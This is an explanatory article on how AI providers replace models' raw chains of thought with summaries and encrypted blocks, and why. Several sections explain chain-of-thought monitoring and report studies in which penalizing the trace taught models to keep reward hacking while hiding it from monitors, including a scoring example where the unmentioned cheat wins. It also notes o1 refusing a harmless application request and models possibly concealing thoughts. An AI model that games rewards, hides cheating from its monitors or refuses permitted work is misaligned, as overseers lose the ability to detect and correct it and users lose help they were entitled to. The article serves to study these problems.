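# Reasoning summaries: what AI providers show in place of a model's hidden chain of thought

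## What is a reasoning summary?

A reasoning summary is a short account of the reasoning that an AI model wrote out before answering a question. A model, often a different one, writes the summary, which the user sees in place of the reasoning itself. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced the practice to a wide public in September 2024 with its o1 model. Google and Anthropic now do much the same for their Gemini and Claude models. Google calls the results "thought summaries", and Anthropic calls them "summarized thinking".

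### Models that write before they answer

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model produces its reply one token at a time and spends a roughly fixed amount of computation on each. That is enough for naming the capital of France but poorly suited to a problem where each step depends on the last. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why writing out intermediate steps helps. Within a single pass through its network, a model has no good way to keep working until it reaches some stopping point. Writing lets it record a partial result and build the next step on it, so a hard problem can take more steps than an easy one.

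Developers train reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering. The text a model writes as it does this is its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) compares systems with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" straight away, then argued line by line that this fit. The reasoning system went through the clues first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

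Reasoning models typically try and discard approaches as they work. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, that training had taught the model to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. A chain of thought therefore tends to be long and untidy. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

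### One problem in three forms

In an old puzzle, a snail sits at the bottom of a ten-metre well. Each day it climbs three metres, and each night it slips back two. On which day does it get out? The three texts below are an invented example, not real model output.

The raw trace is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it, unedited and uncut. Here it might run:

> The snail climbs 3 metres and slips 2, so it gains 1 metre a day. The well is 10 metres deep, so day 10. Wait, no. That has it slipping back on the last night too, and once it's over the rim it doesn't slip. I remember this one with a 30-foot well, where the answer is 28 and not 30. So probably 8 here. Check it. After 7 days and nights it's at 7 metres. Day 8, up 3, that's 10, out. And day 7? Starts at 6, gets to 9. Not enough. So day 8.

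The summarizer is the model that turns the raw trace into a reasoning summary. It might produce this:

> **Tracking the snail's climb**
>
> I worked out that the snail gains one metre per full day, then allowed for the last day, when it reaches the top and no longer slips. It starts day 8 at seven metres and climbs the remaining three.

And the final answer:

> The snail gets out on day 8.

The summary is less than half as long as the trace and contains nothing false, but it omits two things. The first is the model's initial conclusion, "day 10". Without it, a reader would suppose that the model had allowed for the last day from the start. The second is the remark about the 30-foot well, where the number 8 first appears as a guess from a similar puzzle, before any arithmetic supports it. A user who knew that might check the arithmetic more carefully.

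The "I" in the summary may also mislead, because the summarizer did not solve the problem. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, has the same form as the snail summary, with a bold heading followed by a few first-person sentences. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, a separate model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them.

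### Degrees of disclosure

Providers can show all of a model's chain of thought, none of it, or something in between. For the snail problem, the main options would look roughly like this.

| Degree of disclosure | What the user sees besides the answer |
|---|---|
| Full raw trace | All of the working, with the wrong "day 10" and the remark about the 30-foot well |
| Detailed summary | A few sentences on the daily gain, the exception for the last day and the climb on day 8 |
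| Short headings | "Tracking the snail's climb", "Checking the last day" |
| Nothing readable | At most a count of the tokens in the working |

Full raw traces are common among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, released by a Chinese company in January 2025, is the best-known example. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers one interface to many companies' models, notes in its *Reasoning Tokens* documentation that most models and providers return the reasoning text, but some, such as OpenAI's o-series, do not.

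The same model can be at different levels for different people. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give developers the raw trace, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) tells those developers not to pass it on to their users and recommends a summary instead. A company that hosts someone else's model can also move it down the table. Cerebras, for instance, offers the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash with its reasoning either raw or hidden. When the reasoning is hidden, the model still generates it and the tokens still count.

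OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ordinarily give developers who use their main commercial models no more than a detailed summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI and Google send a summary only if the developer requests one. OpenAI offers "concise" or "detailed" versions, depending on the model.

Headings give the topic of a stretch of reasoning but little of its content. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report for o1, reproduces part of a chain of thought in which o1 reasoned its way to refusing a harmless request for help with a university application. In several places, a bracketed label such as "Reasoning about the study plan" replaces a passage of reasoning, so readers can see what the passage was about but not what the model concluded. Anthropic's "updates" setting, for models that carry out long tasks with software tools, is similarly brief. It leaves the reasoning blank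 and returns only short progress notes between actions. In Anthropic's sample, a note describes a fault in some code and names the file the model will edit to fix it.

At the bottom of the table, the user gets the answer and no account of the reasoning. This is now the default for developers on Anthropic's newest models. Their software receives an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the raw trace, which it sends back with the next request so that the model can resume its work. Providers still report the number of reasoning tokens, because they charge for them. In one sample record from OpenAI, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the developer would pay for the whole output but be able to read only about a seventh of it.

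Raw traces matter commercially partly because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A raw trace gives the model being trained worked solutions to imitate as well as final answers.

### Why a summary is partial disclosure

A summary can give users useful information. The one for the snail problem shows that the model assumed the snail stops slipping once it is out, and it includes enough arithmetic for a reader to check the answer independently. Google recommends that developers who get a disappointing result read the summary to see how the model broke down the task, then adjust their instructions.

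But the provider decides what goes into the summary. OpenAI trained the summarizer for o1 to avoid content that its policies disallow. In its advice on gpt-oss, the company describes the summarizer in its own products as a model that "reviews and blocks harmful content". So the summarizer both shortens and filters, and the reader sees only the result. If the remark about the 30-foot well is missing, the reader can't tell whether the summarizer treated it as a detail, a rule excluded it, or the summarizer made a mistake.

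A reasoning summary is selective, like the abstract of a scientific paper, but its users usually have no full text to check it against, as readers of an abstract do. No setting on Anthropic's models returns the raw trace, and on several recent models a request that tries to elicit the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. A developer can therefore pay for the full trace and store it in encrypted form but can't read it, and has to trust that the summary is accurate.

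### Summary fidelity and trace faithfulness

Accuracy can mean two different things here, and discussions of hidden reasoning often run them together.

Summary fidelity is how completely and accurately a summary conveys the contents of the raw trace. Anyone with both texts can judge it by comparing them. The snail summary does well on accuracy and less well on completeness.

Trace faithfulness is how well the raw trace reflects what produced the model's answer. It depends on the model's computation as well as the text, so reading the trace isn't enough to establish it. Suppose the ten-metre version of the puzzle appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model would have answered "day 8" with or without any working. The day-by-day check in the trace would still be correct, but it would have nothing to do with why the model answered 8. Nwadike and colleagues therefore treat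 a trace's validity and its faithfulness as separate things to evaluate.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the idea a more exact form. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning the prompt influences the answer by way of the chain of thought:

P → C → A

In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, P → A, which bypasses the chain of thought. The paper then distinguishes sufficiency, which means that the chain of thought contains the information needed to reach the answer, from necessity, which means that the model actually uses it. The snail trace is sufficient, since a reader can get from it to day 8. But a reader can't tell from the trace alone whether it was necessary, because a trace that the model wrote to fit an answer it already had could look exactly the same.

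A reasoning summary adds one more arrow to this picture, from C to the summary S. Errors can enter at either arrow. The summary may accurately report a trace that had no bearing on the answer, or the trace may record exactly how the model reached its answer but the summarizer may drop the step that mattered. To learn from a summary why a model answered as it did, a reader needs the trace to reflect how the model reached its answer and the summary to report that trace faithfully.

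Some of the confusion arises because writers use "faithful" to describe both how well a summary reflects the full chain of thought and how well the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay by Asimov's Addendum on AI companies' disclosure policies, uses the word in both senses but keeps the two questions separate. It says that outsiders have few tools for judging the faithfulness of summaries, and even fewer for judging that of the chain of thought. OpenAI described the second question as open in the *o1 System Card*.

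Fidelity and faithfulness also require different tests. To measure fidelity, a researcher compares the raw trace with its summary. For a closed model, only the provider and those it grants access can do this. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to investigate the model itself. One method in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares how much the answer depends on the tokens of the prompt with how much it depends on those of the chain of thought. It uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in its inputs. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, which a full raw trace would not provide.

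## How are reasoning summaries made and delivered?

Suppose a developer's program asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 (the largest whole number that divides both), an example from Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI and Google handle such a request in much the same order. The program sends the question through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, along with settings for how much effort the model should put in and whether the developer wants a summary.

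### From question to answer

Claude reasons first, though it can skip this step for an easy question, leaving nothing to summarize. In this example, it uses Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor, dividing the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The raw trace builds up on Anthropic's servers.

A summarizer condenses the trace, and the developer starts to receive the summary before the answer. In Anthropic's sample, the summary arrives in two pieces. The first names the method and gives the first division, 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. The second gives the two remaining divisions and the result, 21. The encrypted reasoning block follows as a string of unreadable characters, which is a copy of the full trace that only the provider can decrypt. The answer arrives last, as ordinary text.

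The summarizer starts before the model finishes. Google describes its streamed summaries as "rolling, incremental summaries during generation", and Anthropic says its own add very little delay. In autumn 2025 Anthropic warned developers that the text might arrive in uneven chunks, because its system processes content in batches. When a summary streams, its opening therefore can't reflect how the reasoning ends.

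On a long problem, this could affect what the user reads. If the model spends two pages on a wrong approach, the user may read a confident account of that approach and later an account of the model abandoning it. A summarizer with the whole trace could leave out the wrong approach, as the one in the snail example did. Google gives developers who don't stream the response a single final summary, but it doesn't say whether its system writes that summary from the complete trace or joins the pieces together.

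Models that use tools, such as web search or a code editor, can reason in several stretches separated by tool calls. Anthropic gives each stretch its own summary and encrypted block. A summarizer also shortens the progress updates that newer Claude models write between tool calls, usually to a sentence or two. When the program sends the block back, the model receives the full update rather than the shortened one.

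### Which model writes the summary

The most specific public description of how summaries are made concerns deep research, a ChatGPT feature that uses an early version of OpenAI's o3 model to search the web and write long reports. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), ChatGPT summarizes the chains of thought with "a second, custom-prompted OpenAI o3-mini model", meaning a smaller general-purpose model given special instructions. OpenAI ran its standard safety tests on both this model and the one doing the research. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* also reports on a "Chain of Thought summarizer" separately from the two models in its title, but the name doesn't indicate which model it is.

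Anthropic uses a separate summarizer, which it doesn't name. The thinking model never receives the summary and keeps working from its own trace, so the summary can't affect the answer to that request. The model also can't correct the summary if the summarizer misreads a step.

Google is less clear about which model writes its summaries. A passage on pricing in its current developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, says that thinking models generate full thoughts "and then output summaries". Taken literally, this means the model that reasons also writes the summary. But a brief remark about pricing is weak evidence, and the guide neither describes a separate summarizer nor rules one out.

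OpenAI has said more about what its summarizing step does than about what performs it. In February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, the company began showing ChatGPT users fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the model reviews the raw chain of thought in an added "post-processing step", removes unsafe content and then simplifies complex ideas. The same step gives users who don't speak English the reasoning in their own language. eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports the same description from an OpenAI representative.

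"The model" in that statement is ambiguous. Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) describes o3-mini as thinking freely and then organizing its own thoughts into summaries. The deep research document from the same month mentions a second o3-mini. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI ran another copy of o3-mini with different instructions on the first copy's trace.

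Removing unsafe content under a policy leaves gaps in the text. Simplifying rewords what is left and can make a tangled argument look clearer than it was. Translation rewrites the text again, so someone who asks a question in Polish may be reading a Polish translation of a simplified version of an edited English trace. OpenAI nevertheless called this "the CoT" (chain of thought) in its statement, and TechRadar had to point out that users were getting summaries.

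### What the encrypted block is for

Language models keep no memory between requests, so unless the provider stores the conversation, the developer's program has to send the history again every time. The program has all the ordinary messages, but it lacks the raw trace because the provider has withheld it.

The gap matters most when a model uses tools. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks about the weather in Paris. Claude reasons about the question, decides to call a weather service and stops. The developer's program looks up the weather and sends the result back in a second request. For the model, the two requests are parts of a single reply, and it needs the reasoning from the first part to finish the second. Losing that reasoning would matter more in a harder task, such as when a model spends several thousand tokens working out why a program crashes and then asks to open a file.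 It would receive the file without the reasoning that led it to ask.

The encrypted reasoning block solves this in a few steps:

1. The provider's server encrypts the full trace and attaches it to the response.
2. The developer's program stores the block, unread, with the rest of the conversation.
3. The program returns the block unchanged with its next request.
4. The server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back in front of the model, which carries on from there.

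The model does not use the summary when a program sends earlier reasoning back. If a developer on Anthropic's API types something into the empty text field of an omitted block before returning it, the server ignores the text. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, OpenAI's model likewise works from the encrypted reasoning, not the summary. Anthropic also uses the block to check that Claude generated the reasoning that a program sends back.

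Providers use different names for the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic puts the encrypted copy in a field called "signature". Google has "thought signatures", which it describes as encrypted representations of the model's internal reasoning, and sends one even when the model has barely reasoned. OpenAI calls the contents of its blocks encrypted reasoning tokens.

Developers can also let the provider hold the reasoning. OpenAI and Google both offer to store the conversation on their servers, so a program only has to send the previous response's identifier. Some customers don't want their data stored, such as companies that have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of it. Encrypted blocks let the provider resume the work without having kept a copy. OpenAI now includes the blocks automatically whenever it isn't storing responses, though its guide from earlier in 2026 told developers they had to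 ask for them. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* argues for using them on the grounds that giving a model its earlier reasoning keeps it at its most capable and costs the least.

Only some models can read a given block. OpenAI drops a block if the developer switches to a model in another family or to a less capable model in the same family, and describes such rules as safeguards against distillation. At Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but not vice versa. When a conversation moves to a model that can't read the earlier blocks, that model has only the visible messages, without the reasoning behind them.

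### Settings in late 2026

The current documentation covers what developers can get through each company's API. Apps such as ChatGPT have their own displays, which the API settings don't describe.

OpenAI lets developers request a summary by choosing "auto", "concise" or "detailed". The "auto" setting gives the most detailed summary available for the model, which for most models today is the same as "detailed". Some models support only one level, such as "concise" for OpenAI's computer-use model and "detailed" for o4-mini. Developers may have to verify their organization with OpenAI before getting summaries from its latest models.

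Google's setting has two values, "auto" and "none", so a developer can ask for a summary but can't choose its length. Google offers summaries to users of both its free and paid services.

Anthropic calls its two main displays "summarized" and "omitted". Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, while later models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, omit it. Anthropic recommends "omitted" for applications that don't show reasoning to their users. It says the main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner, because the server doesn't send a summary first. Another display, "updates", is still in beta.

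According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's API returns the chain of thought itself, in readable form, in a separate field next to the answer. An older DeepSeek page told developers that they could "view, display, and distill" it. Two models from the French company Mistral also return the full thinking text, placed before the answer, at high reasoning effort.

| Provider | If the developer changes nothing | What the developer can turn on | How reasoning carries over |
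|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No summary | Concise or detailed summary, depending on the model; verification may be necessary | Encrypted block, or storage at OpenAI |
| Anthropic, newest models | Empty field | Summary, or progress updates only | Encrypted block |
| Google | No summary | Summary, with no choice of length | Encrypted block, or storage at Google |
| DeepSeek, in thinking mode | Raw trace | Not applicable | The raw trace itself |

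As the last column shows, encryption is necessary only if the provider wants the developer to hold the trace without reading it. DeepSeek's models, like Claude, need their earlier reasoning during tool use. DeepSeek's Chinese-language guide, *thinking mode*, tells developers whose requests include tools to send the reasoning from earlier turns back to the API. The developer's program returns it as plain text, so the model can continue from it without encryption.

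Asking for a summary does not guarantee one. Google lists cases where the field comes back empty, such as when a request is so simple that the model didn't reason enough to summarize, or when the reasoning is in the form of images. Developers using OpenAI's API have also found summaries missing for reasons its guide does not explain. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff calls the missing summaries "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request to o3 or o3-pro includes tools. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user named JD42 reported in 2026 that the concise setting had begun to return nothing. An empty field can therefore mean that the model hardly reasoned, or that it reasoned at length but the summary failed to appear. The reasoning-token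 count helps distinguish these cases.

### A worked example: 348 tokens

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* includes a sample usage record, the part of a response that developers can use to estimate their bill. It lists 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking tokens. The thinking count covers the raw trace, regardless of the summary's length. That leaves 36 output tokens, roughly the length of the answer, so about 90% of the output the developer pays for in this example is reasoning.

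With the display set to "summarized", the developer sees the answer and a summary of the 312 reasoning tokens. Anthropic doesn't charge for writing the summary, so the developer is still billed for 348 output tokens. The record doesn't include the summary's length, but the developer can count its tokens and work out the compression ratio. If the summary came to 78 tokens, the ratio would be 312 ÷ 78 = 4. The developer can't tell from the ratio which parts of the reasoning were left out. The ratio also depends on the model. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier, the summary gives the first few lines of reasoning in more detail than the rest, so a trace this short might lose relatively little.

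With "omitted", the developer sees the 36-token answer and an empty field, and pays the same amount. The count of 312 reasoning tokens still shows that Claude reasoned about the question, and that the reasoning was between eight and nine times as long as the answer. A developer who logs these counts could notice that one type of request regularly takes ten times as much reasoning as another, and rewrite the instructions or lower the effort setting. But the count doesn't show what the reasoning contained. Claude might have spent the 312 tokens checking a correct result three times, or on two failed attempts and a third that succeeded by luck, and the record would be identical. For a request without tools, "updates" would show no more than "omitted" does, because progress updates appear only between tool calls.

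Developers can pay for the hidden tokens a second time. Most current Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in context, and Anthropic charges for it as input, usually at a lower rate than output. If the conversation continues and the program sends the block back, the next request includes those 312 tokens along with the visible messages.

OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning tokens in the output total, while Google lists them separately. A sample record in Google's guide has 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 thought tokens, for a total of 530. Comparing the length of visible answers from Anthropic and Google would therefore require subtracting reasoning tokens from Anthropic's output figure but not from Google's.

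If a request reaches its output limit while the model is still reasoning, the developer may get only the count of reasoning tokens. OpenAI warns that developers may then pay for input and reasoning tokens without receiving a visible response. It suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when starting out with these models.

### What providers do not publish

All three companies document the settings for reasoning summaries in detail but say very little about the summarizer. None of their current developer guides names the model that writes the summaries or includes its instructions. OpenAI has said that it gave deep research's summarizer a custom prompt, but it has not released the prompt.

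The companies also say little about how the summarizer selects what to keep. Anthropic says that summarizing "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but doesn't explain what makes an idea key. A model's abandoned first guess, for example, might be clutter or the most informative line in the trace, depending on who is reading and why. OpenAI likewise doesn't define "unsafe" or "complex" in its account of o3-mini. The companies don't say whether the summarizer receives the user's question along with the trace, or how much of the trace it processes at a time.

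When Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning on safety grounds, the response may include a "redacted" block of encrypted data instead of readable text, so the developer can tell that reasoning was withheld. Anthropic doesn't list its criteria for withholding reasoning. OpenAI's guide describes no such marker for its summaries.

Providers can also change how they summarize reasoning. In autumn 2025 Anthropic told developers that its summarization was "subject to change". The apparent staff member who replied in the OpenAI forum mentioned an improved summary pipeline for GPT-5 models and plans to extend it to o3. A researcher who compared summaries from different months could mistake a new summarizer for a change in how the model reasons.

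Developers have little control over the summaries. In another forum thread, *How to specify what information must appear in the reasoning summaries?*, a user asked how to make GPT-5.2's summaries include particular details. According to the reply, developers can adjust the summary's length and the model's reasoning depth, but no prompt or system instruction can shape what the summary contains. The reply recommended asking for the details in the answer, which the reasoning model writes itself.

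## Why do providers show a summary instead of the raw trace?

When OpenAI introduced reasoning summaries with o1 in September 2024, it said it had chosen not to show the raw chain of thought after weighing "multiple factors including user experience, competitive advantage", and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It explained only the monitoring at any length.

OpenAI argued that a hidden chain of thought would let it "read the mind" of the model and perhaps, in future, catch the model manipulating a user. For that to work, the model has to write freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. But without that training, the trace may contain things the company doesn't want users to see, so it hid the trace and had a model write a summary for them.

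OpenAI conceded that this had disadvantages and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. The announcement also showed o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems, so the company didn't object to outsiders reading examples it had picked. It didn't say what it meant by "user experience", but presumably it was thinking of how long and untidy most traces are.

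Another passage in the announcement seems to conflict with OpenAI's refusal to train policy compliance onto the trace. OpenAI reported that building its behaviour policies into the model's chain of thought was an effective way to teach human values. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview responded safely 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the older GPT-4o. Both statements can be true if OpenAI taught the model to reason about the policies but didn't score its traces for complying with them. The announcement doesn't make that distinction, although the case for hiding the trace depends on it.

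### What Anthropic and Google have said

Anthropic at first let users read the model's raw thinking when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons. Users who could watch Claude think would find its answers easier to understand and check. Anthropic's researchers had also used contradictions between what a model thinks and what it tells the user to identify possible deception. And many people found the thinking fascinating to read.

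One drawback listed in the same announcement was that the thinking sounded more detached than Claude's normal replies, because Anthropic had not given it the "character training" that shapes those replies. The company wanted Claude to have "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to, including half-baked and mistaken thoughts. OpenAI left o1's trace untrained for a similar reason, but Anthropic showed users the untrained text and accepted that some would find it frustrating.

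Anthropic was more worried about security. People trying to jailbreak Claude, or get around its safety training, might study its thinking to devise better attacks. The company added, "much more speculatively", that a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be displayed might think in less predictable ways or deliberately hide some thoughts. It expected both problems to get worse as models grew more capable. It also doubted that the thinking fully reflected how Claude reached its decisions. That concern is about trace faithfulness, and it would remain no matter who read the text.

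Anthropic called the display a research preview and did not commit to keeping it. In a footnote, it suggested, as a possible compromise, training the model to be truthful when asked about its thoughts but not to reveal them by default. The Claude 4 models returned summaries instead.

Google has argued publicly for keeping models' reasoning readable, which is different from showing it to users. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that work by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team led to a "tentative industry consensus" on the importance of the chain of thought. They argue that the longer models reason in text that people can follow, the better researchers can study powerful systems, investigate suspicious behaviour and build monitors. Google's own staff must be able to read the trace to do this. Shah and Farquhar don't discuss why Gemini's users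 get a summary, and Google's developer guide presents summaries mainly as an aid to debugging.

### How showing a trace could spoil it

OpenAI's argument assumes that users who saw raw traces would complain about anything crude, alarming or wrong in them. The embarrassed company would want to prevent such traces, and companies usually change what a model writes by training it. As Asimov's Addendum describes the worry, disclosure would create an incentive to moderate the chain of thought during training. The model could then learn to stop writing out its "bad thoughts", which were the reason for reading the trace.

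Such training can backfire because it acts on the text of the trace. In reinforcement learning, the developer's system scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an invented example, a company trains a model to repair broken programs and awards one point whenever the repaired program passes its tests. An honest repair passes 40% of the time. The model can also cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results, which always passes. The company deducts half a point whenever the trace mentions this trick. An honest repair then scores 0.4 points on average, while the trick scores 0.5 if the trace mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so the training favours using the trick without mentioning it.

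| What the model does | Average score, no penalty | Average score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uses the trick and mentions it in the trace | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Uses the trick without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even without the penalty, training favours the trick, but the model gains nothing by hiding it, and a monitor reading the trace would often catch it. The penalty gives the model a reason to leave the trick out of its trace. Increasing the deduction to 0.8 points would lower the score for the openly described trick to 0.2, below the honest repair, but the unmentioned trick would still score highest. The traces would look better to the company while the model continued to cheat.

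The example assumes that the model can carry out the trick without writing about it, which is plausible for simple tricks. Shah and Farquhar's team argues that a model can succeed at complicated ones only by working through the problem in its chain of thought, so at least some of the relevant information must appear there. This would limit how much a penalty could make the model leave out. The team has also developed a framework for judging when a developer can train on the chain of thought without seriously threatening its readability. OpenAI took a stricter position in 2024, when it ruled out training "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace.

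A separate summarizer lets the company correct what users see without changing the reasoning model. If users object to a crude remark, engineers can change the summarizer's instructions or retrain it. The reasoning model receives no score for how the summary reads, so training does not reward it for writing a tidier trace.

This protection lasts only as long as the company keeps the reasoning model and the summarizer separate. If it scored the reasoning model on whether its summaries looked acceptable, it would again be indirectly pressuring the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, since the easiest way to get a clean summary is to give the summarizer a clean trace. If a provider used one model for both jobs, training it to write presentable summaries could also change how it writes when it reasons.

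### What happened when developers penalized the trace

The evidence for the argument goes back to a March 2025 OpenAI study. Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model for "bad thoughts" and found that it could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. The resulting recommendation, to keep reinforcement-learning pressure off the chain of thought, soon came up at other companies. *Scaling "Thinking"*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5, covered whether developers should follow it.

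Google later produced its own evidence by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking had also acted on a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

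Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone reading only the traces might have concluded that the penalty was working.

As a rough estimate, suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. The 61% therefore measures a change in vocabulary and greatly overstates the drop in openly discussed hacks. At the end of the run, a careful monitor could still have found a mention of almost two in three hacks.

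Google also did a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

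Other differences between models may affect how easily this happens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought. As the title suggests, low control is reassuring, because a model with little control over its trace would find it hard to hide things there. According to Cheng, Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most of any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test did not exist yet. If greater control makes concealment easier to learn, the same penalty might do more damage to some models than to others.

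None of these experiments involved users reading the traces. In both companies' studies, the pressure came from a training signal aimed at cheating, and the model stopped mentioning some of its cheating. Users who could see raw traces might complain mostly about swearing, rambling or a cold tone. Training a model to swear less in its reasoning might not teach it to conceal cheating, and Google's result doesn't settle whether it would.

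There is also little evidence that displaying a trace leads a company to train it, and the early history of Claude supports this prediction only weakly. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7's thinking without giving it character training, at least initially, and switched to summaries with the next generation. Summaries may have spared Anthropic from choosing between showing an unattractive trace and training it. But Anthropic had already named jailbreaks as a reason to reconsider displaying the trace, and that reason is unrelated to training.

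### The commercial motive

Some observers suspected from the start that safety was not the main consideration. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison, who builds software on language models and cares about being able to interpret them, was "not at all happy" with the decision to hide the reasoning.

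The way OpenAI introduced o1 gave critics some grounds for suspicion. According to Asimov's Addendum, developers at first received no summary, even though they were paying for every reasoning token. ChatGPT users were already reading summaries. Summaries would have kept unsuitable passages from developers too, so concern about those passages can't explain why developers got nothing. A wish to give rivals as little as possible would explain it, since rivals can sign up as developers, although OpenAI may have had technical reasons too. OpenAI currently restricts which models can read an encrypted reasoning block and describes the restrictions as safeguards against distillation, which shows that the commercial concern hasn't gone away.

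The usual reply is that a company can have both commercial and safety motives. OpenAI named the commercial one in the same sentence as monitoring, and it later used the monitoring it had described as an option. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The company now lists chain-of-thought monitoring among its layers of defence, along with safety training and behavioural testing. This later work suggests that the safety argument it gave in 2024 was more than a pretext.

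That work shows that OpenAI values a trace it hasn't trained to look good, but not that it needs to hide that trace from users. The company's monitors read the trace on its own servers, and would read the same text even if users received a copy. For a hosted model, safety and commercial motives both favour withholding the trace, so the decision to withhold it reveals little about how much each motive counted.

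### Does the argument justify refusing people who ask?

The results from OpenAI and Google support a rule that developers should not reward or punish a model during training for what it writes in its trace. Hiding the trace helps a company follow this rule because it prevents complaints about the trace that might tempt the company to break it. But a company could also show the trace and still follow the rule.

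Anthropic let users read Claude 3.7's thinking, with some safeguards. It labelled the feature a preview and warned that the thinking might be misleading or half-baked. In the rare cases when the thinking touched on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks or child safety, and the potential for harm was high, Anthropic's system would encrypt the relevant part and tell the user it was unavailable. Claude could still think about the dangerous subject while working towards a harmless answer, and users could read the rest of its thinking.

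A company could go further and show a summary by default, with the raw trace available only to people who request it and accept a warning. This would avoid most complaints from people who never wanted to see the trace, but it might not avoid the worst ones. A single user can publish a screenshot of a disturbing trace, and the company would then face the same pressure as if it had shown the trace to everyone. Training pressure is therefore still a reason not to offer even an optional display, but how strong a reason depends on whether the company can resist bad publicity. Secrecy also has a drawback, because if a company did start training its traces to look acceptable, outsiders who had been reading them might notice the change, but readers of summaries probably would not.

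OpenAI advises developers to show users summaries of the raw traces from its open-weight gpt-oss models. Competitors can already read those traces and train on them, so a summary does little to prevent copying. This suggests that OpenAI has other reasons for recommending summaries.

OpenAI's guidance gives two reasons other than monitoring: the trace might contain harmful content, and it might reveal information the developer meant to keep private, such as rules in the model's instructions. For instance, a phone company might instruct its assistant to offer a discount only to customers who threaten to leave. The assistant could follow that rule without mentioning it in its answer, but its reasoning would probably spell it out. OpenAI adds, in its description of gpt-oss's message format, that reasoning messages don't meet the same safety standards as final answers, as one would expect if the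 model's reasoning hadn't been trained to meet them.

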